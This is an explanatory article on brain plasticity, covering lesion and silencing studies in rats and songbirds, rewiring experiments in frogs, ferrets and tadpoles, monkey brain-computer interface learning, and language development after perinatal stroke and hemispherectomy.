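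Earlier research had led Ölveczky's team to expect their trained rats to fail. Much of that research had tested fine movements of the hand or paw, which motor cortex lesions often severely impair. The lever-press task requires accurate timing but little dexterity, so the result supports a claim about learned sequences of fairly simple movements. The rats might well have failed if they had needed to pick up something small between presses.

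### Why a brief silence can do more harm than a lesion

Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced motor cortex with a drug that acted on a far smaller volume of tissue than the lesions had removed, yet it severely disrupted the routine in all five rats. With larger doses, two of them made only a few single presses and earned nothing. Activating motor cortex with light during the task also disrupted the skill, even when the light lasted only 50 milliseconds and was too weak to move a resting rat. It is puzzling that interfering with a small part of motor cortex does so much damage if motor cortex does not contain the skill.

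Otchy and colleagues could examine this in the finches because researchers know much more about the circuit that produces their song. An area called HVC is essential for singing and controls the song's timing. Nif, the area they silenced, excites neurons in HVC. Within about 20 minutes of receiving the drug, the birds' song resembled the babbling of young finches, or of adults that have lost HVC. Injecting the drug just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC is unlikely to explain the change.

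A simplified example shows how silencing Nif could stop HVC from working even if HVC contains the whole song. Suppose HVC is a chain of neurons, each of which fires when its input reaches 10. Each receives 7 from the previous neuron and 4 from Nif, making 11, so the signal travels along the chain. When Nif falls silent, the input drops to 7 and the song stops. If the neurons gradually lower their thresholds to 6, an input of 7 is enough and the old song returns. The bird does not need to relearn the song, because the connections between neurons in the chain have not changed.

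Otchy and colleagues simulated a more realistic version of this process. At first, the simulated songs were slower than usual and often ended early, like those of finches that had recently lost Nif. Either lowering the simulated neurons' thresholds or strengthening their inputs restored the song. The birds' recovery is consistent with both mechanisms, and Otchy and colleagues do not rule out others.

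A brain region is "permissive" if its activity allows another circuit to work but supplies none of the information that the behaviour requires. An "instructive" region does supply such information. Briefly silencing either kind can stop the behaviour, so this test alone cannot distinguish them. A permanent lesion can help distinguish them if the animal has time to recover from the sudden loss of input but no chance to practise the behaviour. If the behaviour then returns in its old form, the missing region was probably permissive.

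The same problem affects other experiments that briefly switch off part of the brain. In Guo and colleagues' *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015), suddenly inhibiting the cortex of mice either prevented a trained reach or froze it partway through. The reach therefore depended on normal cortical activity at that moment, but the instructions for the movement may have come from elsewhere, because the inhibition could have disrupted other circuits, as it did in the finches. However, reaching for and grasping an object takes more dexterity than pressing a lever, and lesion studies independently suggest that dexterity depends on motor cortex.

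### Songs that return while the neurons stay mute

Finches can also recover from severe disruption inside HVC. Torok's doctoral thesis, *Resilience of a precise motor behavior* (2023), includes the manuscript of an experiment that Wang, Torok and colleagues published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024. They used a virus to make excitatory neurons in HVC produce part of the tetanus toxin. Excitatory neurons send signals that make other neurons more likely to fire. The toxin stops them from releasing the chemicals that carry these signals, so they can still fire but cannot affect other neurons. According to the manuscript, the toxin affected most of HVC's excitatory neurons. Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* gives a figure of about 70% of HVC's neurons.

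The songs began to deteriorate within about a day and soon bore little resemblance to the originals. The syllables were most distorted after about 3.5 days, on average, and took about 13.7 days to recover by at least 90%. The birds kept most of their original song, but some syllables never returned and some fine details changed permanently.

The muted neurons had not recovered. Wang, Torok and colleagues stimulated excitatory neurons and recorded from inhibitory neurons nearby. They found a working connection in 11 of 23 pairs in untreated birds, but in none of 19 pairs in treated birds three to four weeks after the injection, when the songs had already returned. Other neurons must therefore have restored the song.

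To find out whether the recovery required practice, the researchers kept some of the birds from singing for ten days. On day 13, these birds' songs were still 44% as distorted as at their worst, compared with 20% for birds that had been free to sing. Most of the improvement had therefore happened without practice, but the songs were not yet normal, so Caltech's statement that the birds sang "as if nothing had happened" goes too far. Once they could sing, they needed only a few dozen attempts to catch up with birds that had sung thousands of times. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only three birds that were kept from singing and four that were not.

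In the meantime, the surviving neurons had begun to receive spontaneous excitatory signals about twice as often as neurons in untreated birds. When the researchers injected only one side of the brain, the rate was 22.8 signals per minute on that side and 9.8 on the other. Local activity in HVC therefore probably triggered the change, since hearing a bad song would have affected both sides.

Simulations suggested why practice might not be necessary. One rule strengthened a synapse when the neurons it connected fired in the right order. With this rule alone, 24 of 25 networks recovered after losing a quarter of their excitatory neurons, but only one of 25 recovered after losing half, because too few neurons were then firing in sequence for the rule to work. Recovery was more reliable when neurons that fired too little could strengthen all their excitatory inputs. Such a rule needs no information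 about how the song should sound, because the surviving connections still contain the song's order.

The simulations matched the birds best when they also included neurons that had previously been silent during singing and could now join the sequence. The recordings did not follow individual neurons from before the injection until the song returned, so it is unclear whether this happens in real birds. Some of the recovering songs support the idea that the old sequence had partly survived. In these songs, syllables switched between an abnormal length and their original length from one attempt to the next before settling on the original. A bird slowly learning a new sequence would more likely approach the right length gradually.

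This kind of recovery fits neither relearning nor self-repair in artificial networks. Connections changed, as they do in relearning, but much of the change occurred without practice. Caltech reports that the researchers suspect the birds rehearsed their songs during sleep. Otchy and colleagues had found that the pattern of activity in HVC recovered mostly overnight after Nif lesions, which is consistent with rehearsal during sleep, but neither study tested whether preventing sleep would prevent recovery.

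Recovery from milder disruption also seems to require little practice. In *The Song Must Go On*, researchers cut through HVC on both sides of the brain, separating its inner and outer parts. The birds' songs became slightly longer and more variable, then largely recovered within days, even in birds that could not hear or sing, though small differences remained in those birds. Earlier experiments that destroyed part of HVC had caused greater disruption, and recovery required hearing. Local adjustments may therefore repair limited damage, while feedback from singing may become important when the damage is more extensive.

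Muting inhibitory neurons, which normally restrain the activity of other neurons, caused a much longer disruption. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), Torok, Luebbert and colleagues used the same toxin to mute some of HVC's inhibitory neurons. By day 10 after the injection, the songs bore no resemblance to the originals. Their structure began to return between days 40 and 50, and by about day 70 they were very similar to the originals.

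But the brain had not returned to its earlier state. Night-time activity in HVC rose during the first few days, fell below normal by day 20 and was still low when the song recovered. In RA, the area that receives HVC's signals, activity changed in the opposite direction. These activity levels alone would have suggested that the circuit was still impaired, even though the song was nearly back to normal. The recordings came from birds at rest in the dark, so they don't show how closely activity during singing matched the original.

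The song can also return in adult finches that have lost LMAN, an area that young finches need to learn their song. The adults are therefore unlikely to be relearning it the way they first learned it.

### What a lesion can establish

The HVC experiments weaken one inference from the rats and the Nif lesions, that if a skill returns in its old form without practice, the missing tissue had stored none of it. A finch can lose the output of most excitatory neurons in HVC, the area that produces its song, and still recover much of the song without practice. A researcher who first listened two weeks later might conclude that those neurons had never mattered. The recovery shows that enough information survived somewhere to rebuild the song. Some of that information was probably in the part of HVC that remained, because removing the whole of HVC abolishes the song.

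A lesion experiment can therefore show whether an animal needs a region for a particular task at the time of the test. If the animal performs normally, it can now manage without the region, but the region may have contributed earlier, as the rats that lost motor cortex before training show. A region might also influence a skill whenever it is present, even if the animal can perform the skill without it. Detecting that influence would require recording from intact animals and using small, timed disturbances to see what changes.

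The findings also depend on the species. *A robust role for motor cortex* reports that people with damage to motor cortex often have permanent weakness or loss of control in the affected limbs. Monkeys regain the ability to walk, climb and reach for objects, but their precise finger movements stay impaired the longest. In other mammals, lasting deficits are harder to find. Motor cortex could therefore be unnecessary for a rat's lever-press routine but essential for comparable movements in a person.

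## Changing how brains are wired to the senses and the body

To find out what a brain region could do with different connections, which lesions cannot show, researchers leave the tissue in place and connect it to something new. In the 1940s the American neuroscientist Roger Sperry turned the eyes of newts and frogs upside down and crossed nerves in the legs of rats. The animals went on making the wrong movements, which suggests that a brain cannot learn to use every kind of wiring.

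### Rotated eyes and crossed nerves

Sperry had trained under two scientists who expected the opposite (Berlucchi and Marzi, 2024, *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*). Paul Weiss, his doctoral supervisor, had grafted extra limbs onto amphibians next to their own. Nerves grew into the new limbs in no particular order, yet matching muscles in the original and grafted limbs contracted together. Weiss concluded that each muscle responds to its own pattern of impulses, whichever nerve carries it. Sperry next worked with Lashley, who imagined slicing off the cortex, rotating it 180 degrees and letting the cut fibres reconnect at random. Lashley expected this to disturb behaviour very little.

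In rats, Sperry swapped the nerves of muscles that move the foot in opposite directions. The rats' foot movements were reversed and stayed that way. The muscles should have worked normally if they could pick out their own signals, as Weiss thought, and the reversed movements should have improved if the rats could relearn.

The eye experiments had a similar result. Sperry cut a frog's optic nerve, rotated the eye by 180 degrees and let the nerve grow back. When a fly appeared above the frog, the frog struck downwards. Light from above now fell on the part of the retina that used to receive light from below, but the fibres from that part had grown back to their old place in the optic tectum, the midbrain area that guides such strikes. Signals from above therefore reached the part of the tectum that had always received signals from below. Sperry proposed that each nerve fibre and its target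 carry matching chemical labels, an idea known as chemoaffinity.

Chemical labels could explain why the fibres grew back to their old targets, but would not by themselves explain why the errors lasted. Even if the connections between eye and tectum were fixed, a frog might still have learned to aim the opposite way through changes further along the path to its muscles. Sperry's frogs did not learn this, despite repeatedly missing their food.

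Sperry answered Lashley with his own thought experiment. He suggested that scattering the cortex's neurons at random would hardly matter if every neuron kept its original connections and signals took the same time to travel along them. A neuron's role would depend on its connections rather than its position, as with the reordered hidden units of an artificial network.

Later experiments found more flexibility. Pallas (2017), in *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, writes that frogs can eventually correct their wiring and locate objects properly again, whereas Berlucchi and Marzi describe the inverted vision as permanent. Changes in young animals are easier to document. In tadpoles of the African clawed frog, the connections that combine signals from the two eyes can realign after one eye rotates. When researchers grafted a third eye onto a tadpole's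 head, the new eye's fibres competed with those of the other eyes for space in the tectum and formed separate stripes there, which frogs do not normally have.

The labels do not tie each fibre to a fixed position. When researchers removed half of the tectum in adult frogs and fish, the regrowing fibres squeezed the whole map of the visual scene into the remaining half. In newborn hamsters, the map can be compressed in the same way in the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the tectum. Each surviving neuron then has twice as many incoming fibres available, but it still responds to a patch of the scene of normal size and keeps its normal preferences for the size and speed of objects. Blocking NMDA receptors, which help synapses strengthen with use, enlarged the patches, so this adjustment depends on activity as well as on labels. In adult mammals, the optic nerve does not normally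 regrow.

### Sending vision into the auditory cortex

The ferret experiments redirected fibres beyond the visual system. Signals from a ferret's eye normally reach the visual cortex through one part of the thalamus, while signals from the ear reach the auditory cortex through another. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* traces the method to experiments on newborn hamsters, in which a lesion of the superior colliculus made fibres from the eye grow into parts of the thalamus that normally receive few or none.

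In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. They destroyed the superior colliculus, one of the eye's usual targets, and cut the auditory thalamus off from the ear. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex through its existing connections. At this age, fibres from the thalamus are still beneath the cortex, so the new signals could influence the cortex's circuits from the start.

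Neurons in visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle. Neighbouring neurons tend to respond best to the same angle, and the groups for different angles are arranged around central points like the blades of a pinwheel. Once the ferrets were adults, Sharma and colleagues showed them moving stripes at various angles and photographed tiny changes in the light reflected by the cortex, which reveal where it is active. They also injected a tracer that travels back along nerve fibres and marks the cells connected to the injected spot.

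| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual signal in two ferrets |
| Clusters of cells connected to one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| How regularly these clusters repeat | Most regular | In between | Least regular |

Neurons in the rewired cortex were tuned to particular angles as sharply as those in visual cortex, but they formed a less orderly map. The surgeons had not touched the cortex, so the new input must have changed how its internal connections developed, though it did not make the area a complete copy of visual cortex.

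Visual input may not have been entirely new to this tissue, either. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons in the auditory cortex of normal ferrets respond to light. The photographs measure the combined activity of many neurons, so they could miss a scattered minority that responds to light. Still, no normal ferret is known to have an orientation map in its auditory cortex.

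The added vision also impaired hearing. Pallas, who took part in the ferret research, reports that neurons in the rewired cortex needed louder sounds to respond and were less selective about pitch. The usual map, which arranges neurons by the pitch they respond to most strongly, had almost disappeared. Pallas suggests that the visual and pitch maps conflict because a visual scene has two dimensions and pitch has only one.

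### Did the ferrets see with it?

An orientation map could form without the animal using it, so researchers tested whether ferrets used the new pathway by rewiring only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the logic of the test. The ferrets learned to go left when they saw a light and right when they heard a sound, with the lights placed where the normal side of the brain would process them. When the researchers then showed lights to the rewired side, the ferrets went left, whereas they should have gone right if they treated signals in auditory cortex as sounds.

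The rewired side still had a visual cortex, so the ferrets might have been using that. Makin and Krakauer describe two lesions that tested this. Destroying the visual thalamus on the rewired side, which cut off the ordinary visual route, made no significant difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely eliminated responses to light on that side but left responses to sound intact, probably because the other auditory cortex still worked. The rewired area was therefore necessary for responding to light on that side, which recordings of its activity could not have shown.

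The ferrets went left, which shows that they grouped these lights with other lights. Mind Hacks treats the choice as evidence of what the ferrets experienced, but an animal could sort two signals into the same category without experiencing them the same way.

As Makin and Krakauer point out, this test required only detection. In a second experiment, the ferrets used the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though they could not resolve stripes as fine as normal ferrets can. This goes beyond detection, but it doesn't show that the orientation map was useful, because coarse and fine stripes can have the same angle. A direct test would check whether ferrets can distinguish vertical stripes from horizontal ones through the rewired pathway, and whether they lose that ability when the area is destroyed.

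Researchers also disagree about whether the rewired cortex performed a new computation. Visual and auditory cortex have a similar basic circuit: both receive signals from the thalamus in a middle layer, amplify them through loops of excitatory neurons, and use inhibition to restrain neighbouring activity. This circuit might do much the same thing to any signal, producing a preference for pitch when the input comes from the ear and for angle when it comes from the eye. The researchers who ran the light and sound test considered this the simplest explanation. Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked in prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

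This is partly a disagreement about how broadly to define a computation. "Amplify the input and sharpen its differences" describes both auditory and visual cortex, while "work out the angle of a line" describes only visual cortex in a normal ferret. The broad description also leaves out a change in the circuit itself. Sharma and colleagues found that the connections within the rewired area differed from those in normal auditory cortex. Sceptics cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science doubt that the ferrets are an example of multiple realization, because the rewired area's anatomy had become more like that of visual cortex.

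### Tadpoles with eyes on their tails

In 2013 Douglas Blackiston and Michael Levin, biologists at Tufts University, took eye-forming tissue from frog embryos, grafted it near the tails of other embryos and removed the recipients' own eyes. According to Tufts University's *Ectopic Eyes Function Without Connection to Brain* (2013), none of the grafted eyes grew a nerve that reached the brain.

The tadpoles then swam in a dish lit partly red and partly blue, where they received a mild electric shock whenever they entered the red light. The colours swapped places at intervals, so a tadpole could not avoid shocks by staying still. The experiment tested whether the tadpoles would still avoid red once the shocks stopped.

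Whether a tadpole learned depended heavily on where the nerves from its new eye had grown. ZME Science's *tadpoles see eyes in tail* reports on 134 tadpoles. In about half, no nerves grew out of the eye, and in about a quarter they grew towards the gut. In the remaining 31, the nerves reached the spinal cord, and six of these tadpoles (19%) learned. Popular Science's *Scientists Put A Working Eyeball On A Tadpole's Tail* mentions a seventh learner without a spinal connection, but Science News' *Tadpoles with eyes in their tails see the light* says that tadpoles with nerves to the stomach or elsewhere did not learn. Even counting the seventh, only about 1 in 100 tadpoles without a spinal connection learned.

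A connection to the spinal cord therefore seems to have been nearly necessary but far from sufficient, since 25 of the 31 tadpoles that had one failed. Blackiston and Levin did not choose which eyes would connect, so the eyes that sent nerves to the spinal cord may also have been healthier than the others.

Blackiston, Vien and Levin (2017), in *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, tried to control how grafted eyes connected to the tadpoles' nervous systems. They treated the tadpoles with zolmitriptan, a drug that activates certain serotonin receptors. Nerves spread widely from 40% of the treated eyes, compared with fewer than 5% of untreated ones. They also added a test in which triangles rotated beneath the dish, a pattern that sighted tadpoles tend to follow.

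| Tadpoles | Learned to avoid red | Swam with the moving pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Normal eyes | 76% | 80% |
| No eyes | 5% | 38% |
| Tail eye, no drug | 11% | 32% |
| Tail eye, with drug and nerve growth | 33% | 57% |

Without the drug, tadpoles with a tail eye did no better than blind ones, probably because so few of the eyes had connected to anything. With the drug, 8 of 24 tadpoles learned the colour task. The behavioural tests did not include eyeless tadpoles given the drug, so they don't completely rule out an effect of the drug itself. But sighted tadpoles raised in the drug learned less often than untreated ones, which makes a general boost to learning unlikely.

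How the signals travel is still unclear. Blackiston and colleagues examined the brains of 20 tadpoles and found no fibres from the grafted eyes. They suggest that other nerves in the spinal cord relay the signals, or that the eye affects sensory cells in the skin. Popular Science proposes that the spinal cord does some of the processing itself, while Levin thinks the information continues to the brain. The learning results fit either explanation.

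Tadpoles can use an eye on the tail, while Sperry's frogs could not adjust to an upside-down eye, but the tasks were different. Avoiding red light does not require knowing where the light is, so a frog with a rotated eye could presumably do it too. Signals from a rotated eye also reach places in the tectum that already direct movements, which the frog would have to override, whereas signals from a tail eye have no such established effect. The tadpoles had more modest success at following a moving pattern, which is closer to what the frogs had to do.

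### New mappings for a monkey's motor cortex

Surgery changes many connections at once, and nobody can list them all afterwards. A brain-computer interface avoids this problem. Electrodes record the activity of neurons, and a computer uses a formula to turn it into cursor movements on a screen. Researchers know the formula exactly and can replace it instantly, while the brain stays intact.

Sadtler and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used this method with monkeys that moved a cursor using the activity of about 90 neurons or small groups of neurons in motor cortex. Some tended to become active together, while others became quiet as their neighbours grew active, so the population produced only a small part of the patterns that would be possible if they varied independently.

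An example with two neurons shows why this matters. Suppose neurons A and B always fire at the same rate. On a graph with A's rate on one axis and B's on the other, every pattern they produce lies on a diagonal line. The table shows a cursor's velocity under three formulas, with negative numbers for left and positive for right.

| Rates of A and B | Original formula: A + B − 10 | New formula: 10 − A − B | New formula: A − B |
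|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 and 8 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

The formula 10 − A − B swaps left and right, so the monkey can regain control with patterns it already produces, by using high firing rates where it used to use low ones. Under A − B, no pattern on the line moves the cursor. To move it, the monkey must make one neuron fire faster than the other, which it has never done. If the neurons fire together because they share inputs, learning to do this may require changing the connections from those inputs.

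In the experiment, the counterpart of the line was a flat surface with about ten dimensions, which Sadtler and colleagues call the intrinsic manifold. It lay inside a space with about 90 dimensions, one for each recorded unit. The monkeys learned to control the cursor within hours when a new formula required only patterns on the surface, but made much less progress in the same time when it required patterns off the surface. Unlike A − B, the off-surface formulas did not freeze the cursor, and differences in initial performance did not explain the gap in learning.

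In *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*, Oby and colleagues (2019) gave monkeys several days to practise with the harder kind of formula. The monkeys' control of the cursor improved, and their motor cortex began to produce new activity patterns. Because the formula specifies how every pattern moves the cursor, Oby and colleagues could show that the new patterns caused the improvement. This is rarely possible for natural movements, since many unrecorded neurons also affect the muscles.

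The surface that Sadtler and colleagues found therefore limited what the monkeys could learn in a few hours, and a single day of testing would have made some learnable mappings look impossible. There may still be mappings that monkeys can't learn even with long practice. The experiments also used healthy brains, and a lesion might remove some of the patterns an animal relies on, or the connections it needs to form new patterns.

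Sperry's rats also faced a reversed mapping but never mastered it. The differences in species and pathway may each be part of the reason. A cursor depends only on the recorded neurons in motor cortex, whereas a rat's leg muscles are also controlled by reflexes in the spinal cord. Even if the rat's cortex had learned to send the opposite command, those reflexes would still have activated the wrong muscles.

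### Where rewiring goes beyond lesions

The rewired ferrets show that the auditory cortex can support some vision if it receives signals from the eye early enough. Removing this area from a normal ferret would impair its hearing but leave it able to see. From that result alone, researchers might reasonably conclude that the area is for hearing.

The ferret experiment does not show that an injured brain would make such a change by itself. Surgeons had to destroy one target of the eye's fibres and clear another, which Makin and Krakauer stress would never happen spontaneously. The ferrets had this operation a day after birth, and the tadpoles received their eyes as embryos. Both nervous systems developed with the unusual input in place, so neither experiment shows that an adult could adapt to it.

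Age matters even when no new pathway has to form. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months. After it was opened, the kittens saw very poorly with that eye, and most of the neurons recorded in visual cortex responded only to the other one. Closing one eye in adult cats had much less effect. Makin and Krakauer point out that most of these neurons normally respond to both eyes to some extent, so an existing connection could have become dominant, whereas textbooks often say that the open eye "took over" the closed eye's territory. Researchers who followed individual neurons in mice found that the neurons' preference shifted towards the open eye and returned to its earlier state after the closed eye reopened.

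An animal's failure to adapt is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its age, its species and how long it had to learn. Sperry's results are still good evidence that practice alone often cannot overcome wrong connections, but they do not show that the tissue receiving those connections could never have worked with different ones.

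## People who lost brain tissue

A stroke that destroys the language areas of the left hemisphere often leaves an adult with lasting trouble speaking or understanding speech (aphasia), but a baby with similar damage can grow up speaking normally. Basser and Lenneberg drew attention to this contrast in the 1960s by gathering published cases and their own patients' histories, as Newport, Landau and colleagues recount in *Revisiting Lenneberg's Hypotheses About Early Developmental Plasticity*.

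Besides being older, the adult has already learned a language. Researchers can therefore study strokes in adults to learn whether people need the lost tissue to use a language they know, and strokes at birth to learn whether people need it to acquire one. The answers can differ, as they did when Lashley removed rats' visual cortex before or after training. A baby who does well after a stroke is also learning language for the first time, in an unusual way, rather than relearning it.

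### A stroke before the first word

Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, tested 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had had a stroke around the time of birth. Each stroke had damaged at least a third of the cortex supplied by the left middle cerebral artery, which includes the main language areas. The researchers also tested 12 healthy siblings for comparison.

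| Task | Stroke around birth | Healthy siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a spoken sentence is true | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| Matching a tone of voice to an emotion | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Understanding simple sentences | 98% | 99.7% |

Only the gap in the last row was statistically significant, and it is hard to interpret because the test was so easy that almost everyone scored near the maximum. The gap looks tiny, but the stroke group made nearly seven times as many errors. Harder tests are more informative, and the groups did not differ significantly on those. This was true even for sentences with one clause inside another, where the siblings also made mistakes. However, a comparison of 15 people with 12 has only about an even chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, or 12 points on an IQ test.

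Newport and colleagues also chose tasks that needed little memorising or problem-solving, to measure language alone. The stroke group had slower processing and slightly weaker short-term memory than their siblings. These differences could make a fast conversation or a long lecture harder to follow, and the language tests would not detect that difficulty.

The researchers located language activity by scanning participants as they listened to sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and to the same recordings played backwards. The sentences activated mainly the left hemisphere in all 12 siblings. In 14 of the 15 people with strokes, they activated mainly the right hemisphere, in frontal and temporal areas that mirror the usual ones on the left. The remaining person had one of the two smallest lesions.

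Otherwise, neither the size nor the position of the damage made much difference. Some participants seemed to have enough healthy tissue on the left for part of the language network, but the whole network had usually developed on the right. These right-sided areas normally help people recognise emotion in a voice, and they still did so in the stroke group. Language and emotion recognition overlapped less than they would if the siblings' left-sided language activity were flipped onto the right, so the two functions seem to have developed in partly separate areas.

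These results show what is possible after a large stroke at birth, but not what is typical. Newport and colleagues excluded people who had been born early, had epilepsy that drugs could not control or had other conditions affecting the brain. This helped isolate the effect of the stroke, but it also removed many of the people likely to do badly. According to *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* (2024), children who have had a stroke around birth often score well below healthy children on standard language tests into middle childhood. Epilepsy accounts for much of the difference, and children without it often have subtle deficits or none. The participants in Newport's study were also older than most children in earlier research, so some may have caught up after a slow start.

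Younger children provide some evidence that language's move to the right hemisphere matters. In *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children with Perinatal Arterial Ischemic Stroke*, children whose language pathway was stronger on the right than on the left tended to have better language. *Structural networking of the developing brain*, a review, adds that if early damage to this pathway on the left is not followed by a transfer of language, children may have lasting difficulty repeating speech.

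### Growing up without a left temporal lobe

A woman known as EG grew up without most of her left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke before or around birth. She found out at 25, when doctors scanned her brain while treating her for depression. She had finished graduate school and learned Russian, although health professionals told her she should have no more than a fifth-grade vocabulary.

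*Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of tests EG took in her fifties. She scored 99% on a grammar test and 97.6 on an aphasia test where scores below 93.8 indicate aphasia. Her verbal IQ was 130, higher than that of about 98% of people. EG had contacted the university herself to say that she had an interesting brain, and someone with poor language would have been less likely to do so. Her case therefore shows that excellent language is possible without the tissue she lacks, but not that it is common.

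In the scanner, EG read sentences and lists of made-up words. Her right hemisphere responded to the sentences much as the left hemisphere does in most people, and its temporal lobe responded even more strongly. Her left frontal lobe is intact and contains the tissue that would normally become a frontal language area, but it did not respond more to sentences than to made-up words in 2016 or 2019. In 145 people with typical brains, the frontal lobe on the less dominant side did respond more to sentences on average. EG's left frontal lobe responded normally to difficult arithmetic, so the tissue was working.

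Tuckute and colleagues conclude that a frontal language area needs language areas in the temporal lobe on the same side in order to develop. This fits the results from the rewired ferrets, whose auditory cortex came to respond to different features once it received different signals. But a few people in the comparison group also lacked a frontal response on the less dominant side, despite having both temporal lobes. EG might have lacked one even with both temporal lobes. Scanning her twice made a measurement error unlikely, but only studying similar patients could rule out coincidence.

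Each side of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, connects mainly with the opposite side of the cortex, so the cerebellum's language areas are usually stronger on the right. Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026), in *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs*, found that EG's cerebellum favoured the left side for language more strongly than did the cerebellums of 73 of 74 people with typical brains. Yet its right side still contained an area that responded selectively to language, although no language area in the left cortex could have sent it input. The right cerebellum also responded to spoken stories in a girl who was born without a left hemisphere and had no language impairment when tested at 14. Perhaps only some language areas need input from other language areas to develop.

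### Why the mirror image?

The two hemispheres have broadly similar layouts. The right temporal lobe already receives signals about speech and connects with the right frontal lobe, much as its counterpart does on the left. A distant area with different connections would be harder to adapt. However, Newport and colleagues note that sign languages use the same areas as spoken ones, so hearing cannot be the whole explanation.

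The right hemisphere also takes part in language early in life. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Children Use Both Brain Hemispheres to Understand Language, Unlike Adults* reports that children in a study processed sentences in both hemispheres, whereas almost all adults rely on the left. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists in the Right Hemisphere of the Mature Brain* found that adults still show weak activity in the right-hemisphere areas that mirror the main language areas.

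Newport and colleagues propose that a child can learn or keep language after damage to the left hemisphere as long as both hemispheres still take part in language, which may be the case only in the first few years of life. Why the right hemisphere usually stops taking part is less clear. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that the dominant hemisphere may gradually inhibit the other through the connections between them. People born without the main bundle of these connections can have language responses in both hemispheres, which is consistent with this idea. If it is correct, losing the left hemisphere early would also free the right from inhibition.

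These findings suggest that the right-sided areas have a latent capacity for sentence processing. By Makin and Krakauer's criteria, these areas do not receive a new kind of input, and sentence processing is not new to them if healthy children also use them for it. Makin and Krakauer argue that the cortex cannot take on just any function, even early in development. Their view is supported by the fact that language develops in only a few sites after a stroke at birth, since in a fully flexible brain it might have developed almost anywhere.

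But "latent capacity" here means, at most, that a newborn's right hemisphere has circuits that can learn grammar. It has no knowledge of grammar, so the child still needs years of hearing or seeing language. The weak right-hemisphere activity in healthy adults does not show that the right side could manage language alone, since that activity might accompany language without contributing much to it.

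### Recovery from aphasia in adults

About 30% of adults who have a stroke develop aphasia, according to *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*, and fewer than 24% of those recover fully within 18 months. Most improve somewhat in the first six months, and some continue to improve long afterwards. Lesions of the upper temporal lobe are particularly likely to cause lasting aphasia. In adults, recovery depends heavily on surviving left-hemisphere tissue near the lesion. After a stroke at birth, the language network can instead develop in the right hemisphere.

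Adults with aphasia often show more activity in the right hemisphere than healthy adults do, and researchers disagree about whether it helps. In one theory, each hemisphere normally restrains the other, so when damage weakens the left, the right becomes too active and suppresses left-hemisphere tissue that could have recovered. If so, the extra activity should appear in the part of the right hemisphere opposite the lesion, and people with more of it should have worse language skills.

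*Induction of neuroplasticity and recovery in post-stroke aphasia by non-invasive brain stimulation* (2013) describes an analysis of brain scans from 105 people with aphasia and 129 without it. Several mirror-image areas on the right seemed to help with language, but one frontal area, the right pars triangularis, seemed inefficient or even harmful. Several small trials used magnetic pulses to suppress this area, and patients' language improved.

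*Right Hemisphere Remapping of Naming Functions Depends on Lesion Size and Location in Poststroke Aphasia*, by contrast, found that when patients silently named objects, damage to part of the left frontal lobe and the nearby insula was associated with less activity in the right frontal lobe, even after the researchers accounted for lesion size. Activity there was not related to how well patients could name things.

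Comparing patients cannot easily show whether right-hemisphere activity helps or harms language after damage to the left. The right hemisphere might always help a little, and people might use it more when they have lost more of the left. Those with the largest lesions would then have both the most right-sided activity and the worst language, so the activity would look harmful. Magnetic stimulation is a better test because it changes the activity directly. But even if suppressing one area improves language, neighbouring areas may still be helping, so the same treatment could do harm if aimed slightly differently.

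Research on healthy adults points towards the opposite treatment. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing* suggests that restoring some of the right hemisphere's childhood activity might help adults recover. Newport and colleagues judge that the shifts to the right hemisphere that do occur in adults are modest and cannot make up for losing the left-sided network.

### Living with one hemisphere

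When drugs cannot control severe epilepsy that starts on one side of the brain, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect that whole hemisphere. These operations provide the strongest evidence that a right hemisphere can support language alone, because complete removal of the left hemisphere leaves no tissue there that could contribute. In people with strokes, surviving tissue on the left might still be contributing, and scans show only which areas are active.

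Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues studied six adults who had one brain hemisphere removed as children (*Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, 2019). The table gives their scores on two parts of an IQ test, each with a general population average of 100.

| Hemisphere removed | Cause of the epilepsy | Age at surgery | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual organisation |
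|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Malformed cortex | 3 months | 91 | 72 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 11 years | 118 | 86 |

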